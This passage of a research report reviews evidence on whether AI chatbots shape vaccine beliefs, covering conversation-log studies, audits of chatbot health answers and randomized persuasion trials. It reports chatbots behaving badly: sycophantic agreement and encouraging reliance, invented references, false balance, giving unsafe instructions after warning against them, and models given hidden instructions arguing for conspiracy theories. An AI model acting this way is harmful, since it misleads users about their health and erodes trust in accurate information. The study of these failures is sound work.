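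Many of these questions are harmless because the treatment they suggest is sensible. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 leading questions to see how many asked about an inappropriate treatment. They agreed that 18 (24%) did, and disagreed about another 18. Multiplying the 24% by the share of treatment requests that were leading suggests that 5% or 6% of treatment requests both led the chatbot and pointed it towards something clearly inappropriate. In some, people asked what dose of a herb or supplement to take when it wasn't an accepted treatment. Those are close in form to the question about vaccine ingredients, but nobody has published a rate for vaccines.

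The study has little evidence on how chatbots responded, because the team focused on users' messages and considered many of the replies out of date. It describes one parent who wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only a professional should do it, but then gave instructions anyway.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, whose records run to February 2026, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They called a conversation high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower. Between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The rate was 8% to 12% for general health information, which probably includes most vaccine questions, and 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions. But the ratings measure likely harm to the user, so a reply could be wrong about autism and still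 be rated safe.

One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that in a quarter of them ChatGPT had encouraged unhealthy behaviour or reliance on itself. The paper attributes this mainly to sycophancy. Most of these cases were in conversations about emotional problems, so they don't show how often ChatGPT goes along with a false factual claim. The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though the newest model in the data, GPT-5.2, did better in India and Nigeria.

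If a chatbot accepts a false assumption, the user probably won't ask it for proof. Researchers at Rutgers University found that people asked for evidence in 0.22% of their political conversations with ChatGPT and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of the cases where they disputed an answer, they were mainly restating a view they already held. People may well behave similarly in conversations about vaccines.

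Someone who asks which vaccine ingredient causes autism probably already suspected vaccines. An agreeable reply might move that person from "probably true" to "definitely true", but this wouldn't add to the 15-point gap because both answers count as endorsing the claim. A reply that challenged the assumption could narrow the gap. Chatbots would widen it only if they persuaded people who had been leaning towards "false", and those people are less likely to ask a question that assumes the claim is true.

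### Connecting conversations to beliefs

None of these studies measured what users believed about vaccines before or after a conversation, or linked the records to answers in a poll like KFF's. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how people interpreted Copilot's replies or whether they later saw a doctor. In studies that rely on volunteers, the people willing to give researchers their private conversations may be more trusting than average, and so less likely to doubt vaccines.

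Researchers could fill much of this gap with a panel like the one at Rutgers by surveying its members repeatedly and searching their conversations for vaccine questions. If only 1% of the 65,689 adults had asked about vaccines, the sample would include more than 650 people, enough to detect a change in belief much smaller than 15 points.

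## Tests of what chatbots say about vaccines

Even if few weekly AI health users ask about vaccines, those who do could get false answers. Researchers check for this with audits, asking chatbots a set list of questions and grading the answers. Audits of health answers in general have produced alarming results, but chatbots have usually done well on vaccines.

### The BMJ Open audit

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, and six colleagues tested five chatbots. Their widely reported audit came out in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and collected 250 answers. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Meta AI's Llama 3.3,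 Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dated from November 2022, and OpenAI had released several better models by the time of the test.

Some questions were closed, often with a single right answer, and others were open, usually asking for a list. Two experts in each subject graded the answers as not problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. The graders also looked for missing information and false balance, which means presenting a settled scientific question as if it were still open.

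By this standard, 49.6% of the answers were problematic: 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Open questions produced far more of the highly problematic answers. The counts in the outer columns below come from Ticong (2026), *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*. The middle column is based on the assumption that half the questions were open.

| Kind of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
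|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open | 51 | 34 | 40 |

About 7% of answers to closed questions were highly problematic, compared with 32% of answers to open ones. Ticong points out that open questions are closer to what people usually type.

The chatbots did best on vaccines. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives a standardised score for each subject, with lower scores being better. Vaccines scored −2.57 and cancer −2.12, while stem cells scored +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. These scores don't translate directly into percentages of bad answers. The share of bad answers about vaccines was presumably below the overall 49.6%, perhaps by a lot.

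The researchers also worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, which BMJ Group acknowledges may have overstated how common problematic answers are. But some of the vaccine questions were straightforward, such as "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" and "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" An accurate answer to the second could still mislead a parent if it listed the risks without mentioning how rare they are.

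Grok had the highest share of problematic answers (58%), followed by ChatGPT (52%) and Meta AI (50%), according to *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. BMJ Group's press release gives 58% as Grok's share of highly problematic answers alone. That is probably a mistake, because Grok would then account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, even though BMJ Group also reports that quality did not differ significantly among the chatbots. Each chatbot gave only ten answers on vaccines, too few to rank them on that subject.

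For comparison, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which doctors rated four chatbots' answers to 222 ordinary patient questions about general medicine, women's health and children's health. They rated between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers problematic, and between 5% and 13% unsafe, though the questions weren't designed to cause mistakes. These rates may not apply to questions like "Do vaccines cause autism?", which has thousands of standard answers online, because patients' questions about symptoms often have none.

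### Audits of vaccine answers

In the same month as Tiller's tests, Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues questioned four chatbots about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. For their paper, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (2026), they posed as 22-year-old men and women and held two conversations with each chatbot, asking 21 to 24 questions each time. Some questions came from popular Google searches and others from a questionnaire that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies, including the idea that the government is hiding a link between vaccines and autism.

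None of the chatbots opposed vaccination in any answer. The team found no wrong figures, but it did find some muddled answers. Claude, for example, first said that no group has significantly more problems with HPV vaccines, then listed groups who should avoid them. A stricter grader might have rated that answer somewhat problematic, which may partly explain why this audit's findings differ so much from Tiller's.

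In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, nine experts rated ChatGPT-4o's answers to 20 common questions about vaccine hesitancy. They gave the answers an average of 8.9 for scientific accuracy and 9.4 for being easy to understand, but only 4.5 on the same scale for citing sources. The paper also cites an earlier study by Fiore and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT-4.0 and Gemini Advanced responded appropriately to 94.7% of 38 questions about vaccine myths listed by the World Health Organization.

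In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They took 11 myths from a list by Germany's public health institute and presented each myth to each chatbot in two ways, which gave 66 answers. Two medical experts, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, agreed that all 66 refuted the myth. The chatbots could still sometimes fail, because even if 4.4% of such answers were bad, a sample of 66 would contain no bad answers about one time in 20.

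All five authors work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines and has an interest in seeing the myths refuted. They published the ratings, so others can at least check the totals. Reis and colleagues say they ran every test in July 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until 7 August, so either the month or the name of the model must be wrong.

The newest formal audit is *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, March 2026). It tested four free chatbots on 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish, taken from a Polish public health website. Gemini 3 got 88 right, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87, Microsoft's Copilot got 83 and ChatGPT-5.3 got 77. Many of the errors were about details that matter little to this report, such as which vaccines are compulsory in Poland. All four chose the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine.

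Multiple-choice questions are easier in one way, since the right answer is always among the options. But the chatbot must pick one option, even when it might otherwise have explained that two are partly right. Scores of 86% to 98% therefore show that chatbots can identify most of the standard facts, but they don't measure what chatbots would write to a worried parent.

An even more recent University of Pennsylvania blog post, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026), reports that ChatGPT's answers were generally based on evidence. The test was informal, and the post doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT.

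| Audit | Date of test | Chatbots | Result on vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Open audit | February 2025 | ChatGPT 3.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 | Best of five subjects |
| Laily and colleagues | February 2025 | ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Docus | No answer opposed vaccination |
| Reis and colleagues | Mid-2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 of 66 refuted the myth |
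| Siebielec and Raciborski | March 2026 | ChatGPT-5.3, Copilot, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 | 86% to 98% correct |
| Ross | Published October 2026 | ChatGPT, version not stated | Generally based on evidence |

### How far the tests lag behind

None of the formal audits covers the models that people are using in December 2026. Siebielec and Raciborski's tests are more than eight months old, and the main companies have since released new generations of models. The BMJ Open tests are 22 months old. Journal publication causes much of the delay. Tiller's results took 14 months to appear and those of Reis and colleagues took about a year, so readers in April 2026 saw headlines about chatbots that had mostly gone out of use.

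In the records that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the share of risky health conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1, so we can't assume that newer models are better on every measure.

The delay matters less for explaining KFF's poll, because any effect chatbots had on people's beliefs by May 2026 must have come from earlier answers, many of them given by the models in the table. The March 2026 audit finished about six weeks before KFF's interviews began, so it probably covers chatbots that respondents were using at the time.

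### How well the tests cover KFF's four claims

No published audit appears to have put KFF's four statements to chatbots in KFF's words, and the coverage of the underlying ideas is uneven.

The supposed link between vaccines and autism has had the most attention. When Spanish researchers asked GPT-4 about it, the model replied that no credible scientific evidence supports a link (Finnegan, 2025, *Vaccine information*). Ross got a similar answer from ChatGPT in 2026, and also asked whether the measles vaccine has killed more people than measles. That question is close to the false claim in KFF's poll that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease.

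Chatbots have been tested less on mRNA vaccines, and the results are slightly worse. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave wrong answers when Siebielec and Raciborski asked whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term adverse reactions. That is a different question from whether mRNA changes DNA, though someone who believes the DNA claim would probably also expect long-term harm. The two chatbots ran on closely related OpenAI models, so their shared mistake is closer to one failure than two. No published study seems to have tested what chatbots say about the claim that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus.

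The widest gap in KFF's poll is on MMR and autism, the subject on which there is the strongest evidence that chatbots answer accurately. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots simply tell people the claim is true, though it would be stronger if anyone had tested all four claims on the same chatbots.

By contrast, *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people on myths and facts about autism and found that the models endorsed more of the myths than the people did. The test covered autism in general, including ideas about parenting, so its overall result can't be read as an error rate on vaccines. But it suggests that a chatbot can reject the most famous myth about autism and still accept less familiar ones.

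### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine instead, so the fairest test of a chatbot's effect may be to compare its answers with search results. The Spanish team, led by Fernández-Pichel, did this for common health questions, including some about vaccines. Finnegan reports that chatbots often gave more focused and relevant answers, because search engines return many pages that don't address the question. About 10% to 15% of the chatbots' answers were still inaccurate. Adding search results to the model's input helped smaller, free models match the best ones.

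*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer comparison by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia rather than vaccine claims. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

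That difference could matter for KFF's figures, because some respondents probably counted these summaries as AI use. If the summaries are also worse on vaccines, audits of ChatGPT and Claude would overstate the quality of the AI answers people read. None of the vaccine audits in the table tested search summaries.

### False balance

A chatbot can mislead without stating anything false. If it answers a question about autism by describing what "supporters" and "critics" of vaccines believe, a reader could reasonably conclude that scientists are divided.

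Tiller told the *Washington Post* reporter Ariana Eunjung Cha that one of Grok's answers in the BMJ Open audit, about COVID-19 vaccines, contained "elements of false balance" and made it seem as though experts still disagreed about whether the vaccines protect against severe illness and death. In Cha's article, *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, Tiller also worries that an authoritative tone gives such answers false credibility. No published audit appears to report how often false balance occurs in answers about vaccines.

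A chatbot can also present both sides because the question asks for them. Siebielec and Raciborski asked each chatbot to list the biggest advantages and disadvantages of making vaccination compulsory for everyone. All four listed herd immunity as an advantage and adverse reactions as a disadvantage. The reviewers judged the lists correct but too vague to use on their own. A reader who learns only that vaccines protect the community and can cause adverse reactions can't tell that the benefit is vastly larger.

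False balance from chatbots would fit KFF's results better than outright falsehoods, since weekly AI health users are more often unsure about false vaccine claims than convinced of them. But even-handed answers should also make some believers doubt those claims. They would widen the gap on MMR and autism only if they moved more people from "probably false" to "probably true" than the other way.

### Sycophancy

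Reis and colleagues tested whether chatbots agree with a user who believes a myth. In one version of each question, they asked whether the myth was true. In the other, they posed as a believer who said experts agreed the myth was true and asked the chatbot to gather evidence for it. The chatbots refuted the myths in both versions, and the median accuracy score was 4.5 out of 5 for each.

The believer's version made the answers harder to follow, so the people with the most to learn from a correction would be less likely to finish reading it. The share of answers that scored at least 4 out of 5 for clarity fell from 97% to 70%. Scores also fell on the Flesch scale, which rates how easy a text is to read from its sentence and word lengths. A score below about 30 means the text is at the level of a college graduate. GPT-5 fell from 35.9 to 30.1, Gemini from 37.8 to 30.0 and Claude from 27.2 to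 21.0.

In a more realistic test, Ross and colleagues at Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT what to tell a doctor in support of a decision not to vaccinate a child. It suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions about specific worries, rather than supplying arguments. It also found a nearby practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but noted that the doctors there would not necessarily sign exemptions.

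In other medical tests, chatbots complied far more often. Cha cites a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In a *Lancet* study from January 2026, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated medical claims and the worst accepted more than half. Cha also describes how researchers invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and posted fake papers about it in 2024. Within weeks, chatbots suggested it to people who described their symptoms, although one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

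The contrast is most likely due to how much has been written against each falsehood. The internet text used to train chatbots includes many refutations of the autism claim, but nobody had rebutted bixonimania because nobody had heard of it. If this is right, chatbots are most likely to mislead people about vaccine rumours that are only days old, but KFF's four claims are all at least several years old.

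No vaccine audit appears to have measured the effect of long conversations, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Reis and colleagues asked each question in a single message and cleared the chat before the next. A user who argues for half an hour might get different answers, especially if the chatbot stores that user's opinions from earlier chats. A 2026 study in *JMIR Infodemiology* tested whether chatbots will write health disinformation on request, which is a separate danger, and found that safeguards differed greatly between products.

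### Invented references

A chatbot can cite a paper that doesn't exist, with a plausible title, real authors and a real journal. In the BMJ Open audit, researchers asked the chatbots for ten scientific references with each closed question. The median reference list scored 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

In the same month, Laily and colleagues found no invented sources. They had asked ordinary questions, and a chatbot that is not asked for ten references can cite just the two it is likely to get right. But a few links were irrelevant to the question. For example, ChatGPT cited a page about feminising hormone therapy in an answer about the safety of the HPV vaccine.

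Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* covers a skin condition rather than vaccines. ChatGPT invented 18% to 50% of its references, and DeepSeek invented 10% to 58%. Claude mostly avoided the problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions. In Ross's test, ChatGPT similarly listed no papers when asked for key ones on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, although it had said it would separate real adverse effects from retracted findings.

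An invented reference does the most harm when it supports a false claim. If the chatbot's answer is correct, the reader still ends up with the right belief, at least at first. But someone who already suspects that health authorities make things up has a reason to remain suspicious after finding that a study cited as evidence of vaccine safety doesn't exist. Few people will discover this if they check chatbots' sources as rarely as the Rutgers panel did in political conversations.

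### The rewritten CDC page

Chatbots that search the web could repeat the CDC's November 2025 text on autism and vaccines, which the Los Angeles Times (2025) called inaccurate and misleading. No one appears to have systematically tested whether they do.

Siebielec and Raciborski ran their audit four months after the change, but their nine topics did not include measles or autism. They asked the chatbots where people should look for information about vaccines, and both ChatGPT and Copilot included the CDC in their lists. Someone who followed that advice and looked up autism would have found the rewritten page, regardless of the chatbot's own answer about autism.

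The only direct evidence is Ross's test, which was a single conversation. Nearly a year after the change, ChatGPT still answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, while relying on the CDC for the recommended ages for each dose. The model could have weighed the page against other sources or not searched for it at all, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which.

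Chatbots can pass on misleading web pages about autism. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots common questions about autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, conditions for which private clinics offer stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from the clinics. But the CDC page has been criticised by hundreds of news stories and medical bodies, far more than have rebutted any given clinic's website, and a search for the page will often return that criticism too.

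A chatbot that can draw only on official sources has no protection against errors in those sources. The White House launched a chatbot of this kind, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong. The chatbot launched four months after KFF's interviews, so it could not have affected the poll's results.

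A proper test would be cheap. Researchers could ask several chatbots the same question about MMR and autism a few hundred times, with web search on and off. They could record how often the answers cite the CDC page and whether the answers that cite it are less clear that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. They would need to repeat the test every few months because developers often update their chatbots.

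### From answers to beliefs

Audits can put a rough limit on how much belief outright false answers could produce. Suppose that 5% of chatbots' answers about vaccines support a false claim, slightly more than the 4.4% that the results of Reis and colleagues leave room for, and that 1% of health conversations concern vaccines, the earlier guess. A person who has one health conversation a week would then receive

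52 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.026 false answers a year,

or about one every 38 years. Even if all of these answers were about MMR and autism, and everyone who read one believed it, a year of use would raise belief among weekly AI health users by only about 2 points, because a fifth of them would have endorsed the claim anyway. The figure rises to about 6 points if the third of weekly users who report asking every day really do have a health conversation daily. KFF's gap is 15 points.

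Either of the assumed percentages could be too low. If 3% of health conversations were about vaccines, the limit would be nearly three times as high. The calculation also leaves out vague or falsely balanced answers, which nobody has counted but which are probably more common than false ones. On the other hand, it assumes that people believe whatever a chatbot tells them, and only a third of recent users in Gallup's survey said they trusted the accuracy of its health information.

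People can read an accurate answer and still come away with a false belief. A parent may stop reading after the first paragraph, or remember that the measles vaccine can in rare cases cause a seizure but forget how that risk compares with the risks of measles. Someone who distrusts the CDC may take a chatbot's agreement with official advice as proof that the chatbot is biased. The experts who grade answers in these audits read each one to the end and already know which claims are false, so their ratings can't measure how often other readers misunderstand or reject an accurate answer. None of the audits measured what ordinary people believed before and after reading the answers.

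## Experiments on whether chatbots change vaccine beliefs

The weekly AI health users in KFF's poll chose to use chatbots, so they may have differed from non-users beforehand. A randomized trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who talks to a chatbot. If researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 parents, the two groups will contain similar numbers of Republicans, heavy TikTok users and people who distrust doctors, and will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups' beliefs then differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot caused the difference.

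A trial measures only the effect of a particular chatbot on the people who took part. In most of the vaccine trials, researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to vaccinate, which ordinary chatbots are not told to do.

### The HPV vaccine trial

University of Pennsylvania researchers published the trial with the fairest comparison in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026. They wanted to know whether a chatbot does better than what health agencies already offer, according to Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). The figures below come from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

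The team recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain through websites that pay people to take surveys. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not had it, or whose vaccination status was unknown. On a scale from 0 to 100, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child in the next 12 months at 27 on average. The team then assigned them at random to one of four groups:

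- One group received no message.
- One group read 589 to 680 words about the vaccine from their own country's health agency.
- One group talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in its usual style of long answers.
- One group talked with GPT-4o after the team had told it to be conversational and keep each message to three sentences.

Reading and chatting each lasted at least three minutes. Both chatbots were given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating and told to change the parent's mind. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, an earlier version of the paper with 930 parents, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked about intent to vaccinate at least a week before the conversation. When the questions before and after a conversation come minutes apart, people can more easily guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly.

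The table shows how many standard deviations higher each group's intent was than that of the parents who received no message. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and here it is about 25 points.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
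| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 | 0.11 | no clear effect |

The government text initially raised intent by 13.5 points. The usual chatbot raised it by about 12, which is not clearly different, and the short-message chatbot by about 8. After 45 days, intent was still 5.9 points higher among parents who had read the text than among those who received nothing, while the effects of both chatbots had faded. The short-message chatbot's small effect at 15 days may be due to chance, since its initial effect was smaller than the other chatbot's and Sehgal and colleagues found no effect at 15 days for either chatbot in the smaller sample.

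Parents spent 70 seconds longer with the usual chatbot than with the government text and found it more empathetic, but rated it less effective. A licensed clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' factual messages and found them all accurate. The government text may have had an unfair advantage, because few hesitant parents would spend three minutes on a health agency's website without being paid.

### From intent to vaccination

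None of the groups in the Pennsylvania trial reported more HPV vaccinations than the parents who received no message. Parents also gave no more to a vaccination charity and were no more likely to click a link to book an appointment. Their intentions about flu and COVID-19 vaccines didn't change either.

One of the researchers, Alison Buttenheim, told Penn Engineering that "vaccination is more than a communication problem", because parents also need time, money and a doctor they can get to. With about 320 parents per group, the trial was also too small to detect a modest effect on vaccination. If 2% of parents who received no message had vaccinated their child within 45 days, the trial would probably have missed a rise to 4%.

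A trial in China had almost the opposite result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes and analysed 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Parents in half the classes could use a chatbot about the HPV vaccine for two weeks, and the others received only the usual local information. At the end, 7.1% of the parents offered the chatbot had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine.

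Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot therefore seems to have got willing parents to act rather than persuading reluctant ones. Part of the effect may have come from the reminders the chatbot group received every four days, which could have prompted some parents to book even without a chatbot.

The same trial shows that asking a chatbot can lead to more contact with health professionals, contrary to the idea that chatbots draw people away from their doctors. Within the two weeks, 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. This chatbot drew on a database of facts that public health experts had checked, including where to get vaccinated, so a general chatbot may not send people to a clinic as often.

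Hou and colleagues also tested whether parents could identify four rumours about HPV and its vaccine. After allowing for other differences, the chatbot group gained 0.32 more correct answers than the other group, or about 8 percentage points per statement. This outcome is closer to KFF's questions than intent is, because it measures what people think is true.

### The 2024 study of conspiracy theories

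Much of the interest in persuasive chatbots began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*. Americans in the study described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the same model about something unrelated. Because the model replied to each person's own evidence, it could address points not covered in a general leaflet.

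In the first experiment, belief on a 0 to 100 scale fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In a second experiment with slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by about 12 points. The effect in the first experiment had not faded when the team contacted participants again after ten days and two months.

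The paper has since needed correction. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not match the paper's stated exclusion rules, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

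Other studies have found similar effects with different models and beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including all three original authors, recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against it or to one of two control groups. The conversation substantially reduced belief. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment on British and American adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and reports in its title that chatbots reduced such beliefs "despite being perceived as AI".

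The effects lasted two months in the conspiracy study but less than 45 days in the HPV trial, possibly because the first measured belief and the second measured parents' intent to vaccinate. A person who learns that a piece of evidence is false can remember that for a long time, while a parent's intent to vaccinate may weaken during a busy week. If so, the conspiracy study is more relevant to KFF's question about belief, while the HPV trial is more useful for predicting what parents will do.

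### Other vaccine trials

The original conspiracy study did not compare the chatbot with a well-written article, so it can't show that conversation itself made the difference. Later HPV vaccine trials did include written materials. In an early trial described by Sehgal and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that a chatbot raised parents' intent to vaccinate by about 4 points more than a CDC brochure did. But parents spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot and were required to spend only one minute on the brochure.

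*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a much larger trial in October 2025, found no significant difference. Researchers recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and assigned each person a CDC brochure, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, or a conversation about something else.

| Rise in intent compared with an unrelated conversation | Sons | Daughters |
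|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| CDC brochure | 8.0 points | 5.5 points |

The chatbot was more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intent by over 30 points, though the researchers only looked for this pattern after seeing the data. About 12% of the chatbot group and 14% of the brochure group dropped out, compared with 5% of those who discussed something other than the vaccine. If the people most hostile to the vaccine left, the chatbot and brochure would look more persuasive than they were. The results held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind.

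There is much less evidence on chatbots and the MMR vaccine, the subject of the widest gap in KFF's poll. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* describes an online trial with hesitant American parents in August and September 2025. The parents read a briefing and then talked with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work through their own doubts and reasons. The combination raised their intent to vaccinate. This suggests that chatbots can help with MMR too, but intent is not the same as belief about autism, since a parent can decide to vaccinate while still worried.

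### What happens when a chatbot argues for a falsehood

All of these trials used chatbots that gave people accurate information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can mislead people just as well, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which makes the participants similar to KFF's malleable middle. The researchers then told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory.

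The table shows how much belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100 and how often the model argued for the theory when told to.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | Argued for it when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% |
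| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% |

On average, people were about as easy to mislead as to correct. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When researchers told it to raise belief in the theory, it argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

When the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims for a theory that were clearly false fell from about 23% to 6%, and its effect on beliefs shrank by about two-thirds. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts that supported a false conclusion. A chatbot could do the same with COVID-19 vaccines by citing the thousands of death reports in VAERS without context. An audit that grades each sentence separately could miss this.

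People also rated the chatbot that argued for their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. But talking to it made them only slightly more willing, or no more willing, to post in support of the theory, while talking to the chatbot that argued against the theory made them much less willing.

The team corrected the false claims in a second conversation immediately afterwards. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the claims ended about 3 points lower than it started. The correction was ethically required, but it prevented the team from measuring how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

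The results apply most directly to chatbots built to deceive people. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to mislead, which someone asking ChatGPT about measles does not do. In the tests by Reis and colleagues, chatbots refuted vaccine myths even when a user asked for evidence supporting the myths.

### Agreement and trust

A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief by agreeing with the user. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues report three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased.

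If the same happens with vaccines, an agreeable chatbot would mainly make existing believers surer, which would do little to widen KFF's gap.

Across their four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. KFF's weekly AI health users probably trust AI more and also use it often, so these results don't show whether they would be easier or harder to persuade than other adults.

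The evidence is less clear on whether people trust a conversation more than a written page. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that people may trust conversational AI more. But parents in the Pennsylvania trial rated both chatbots less effective than the government text. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person, which suggests that the arguments matter more than who appears to be making them.

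### When people and chatbots misunderstand each other

A good answer does not help if the person asks the wrong question or ignores the reply. Bean and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three language models or any other source they liked, such as a search engine. The participants read short medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care.

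When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used other sources.

Digital Health Insights reports that, in their conversations with the models, people often left out details from the scenario or added information partway through that changed the model's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per scenario, of which only 34% were correct, and people listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers. They often failed to pick the correct suggestion from among the wrong ones.

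A question about MMR and autism is much simpler than a diagnosis, because the parent doesn't need to describe symptoms and the answer is the same for everyone. But the trial is still a reason not to assume that a chatbot with a high audit score will leave its users equally well informed.

### How far the trials carry over to KFF's poll

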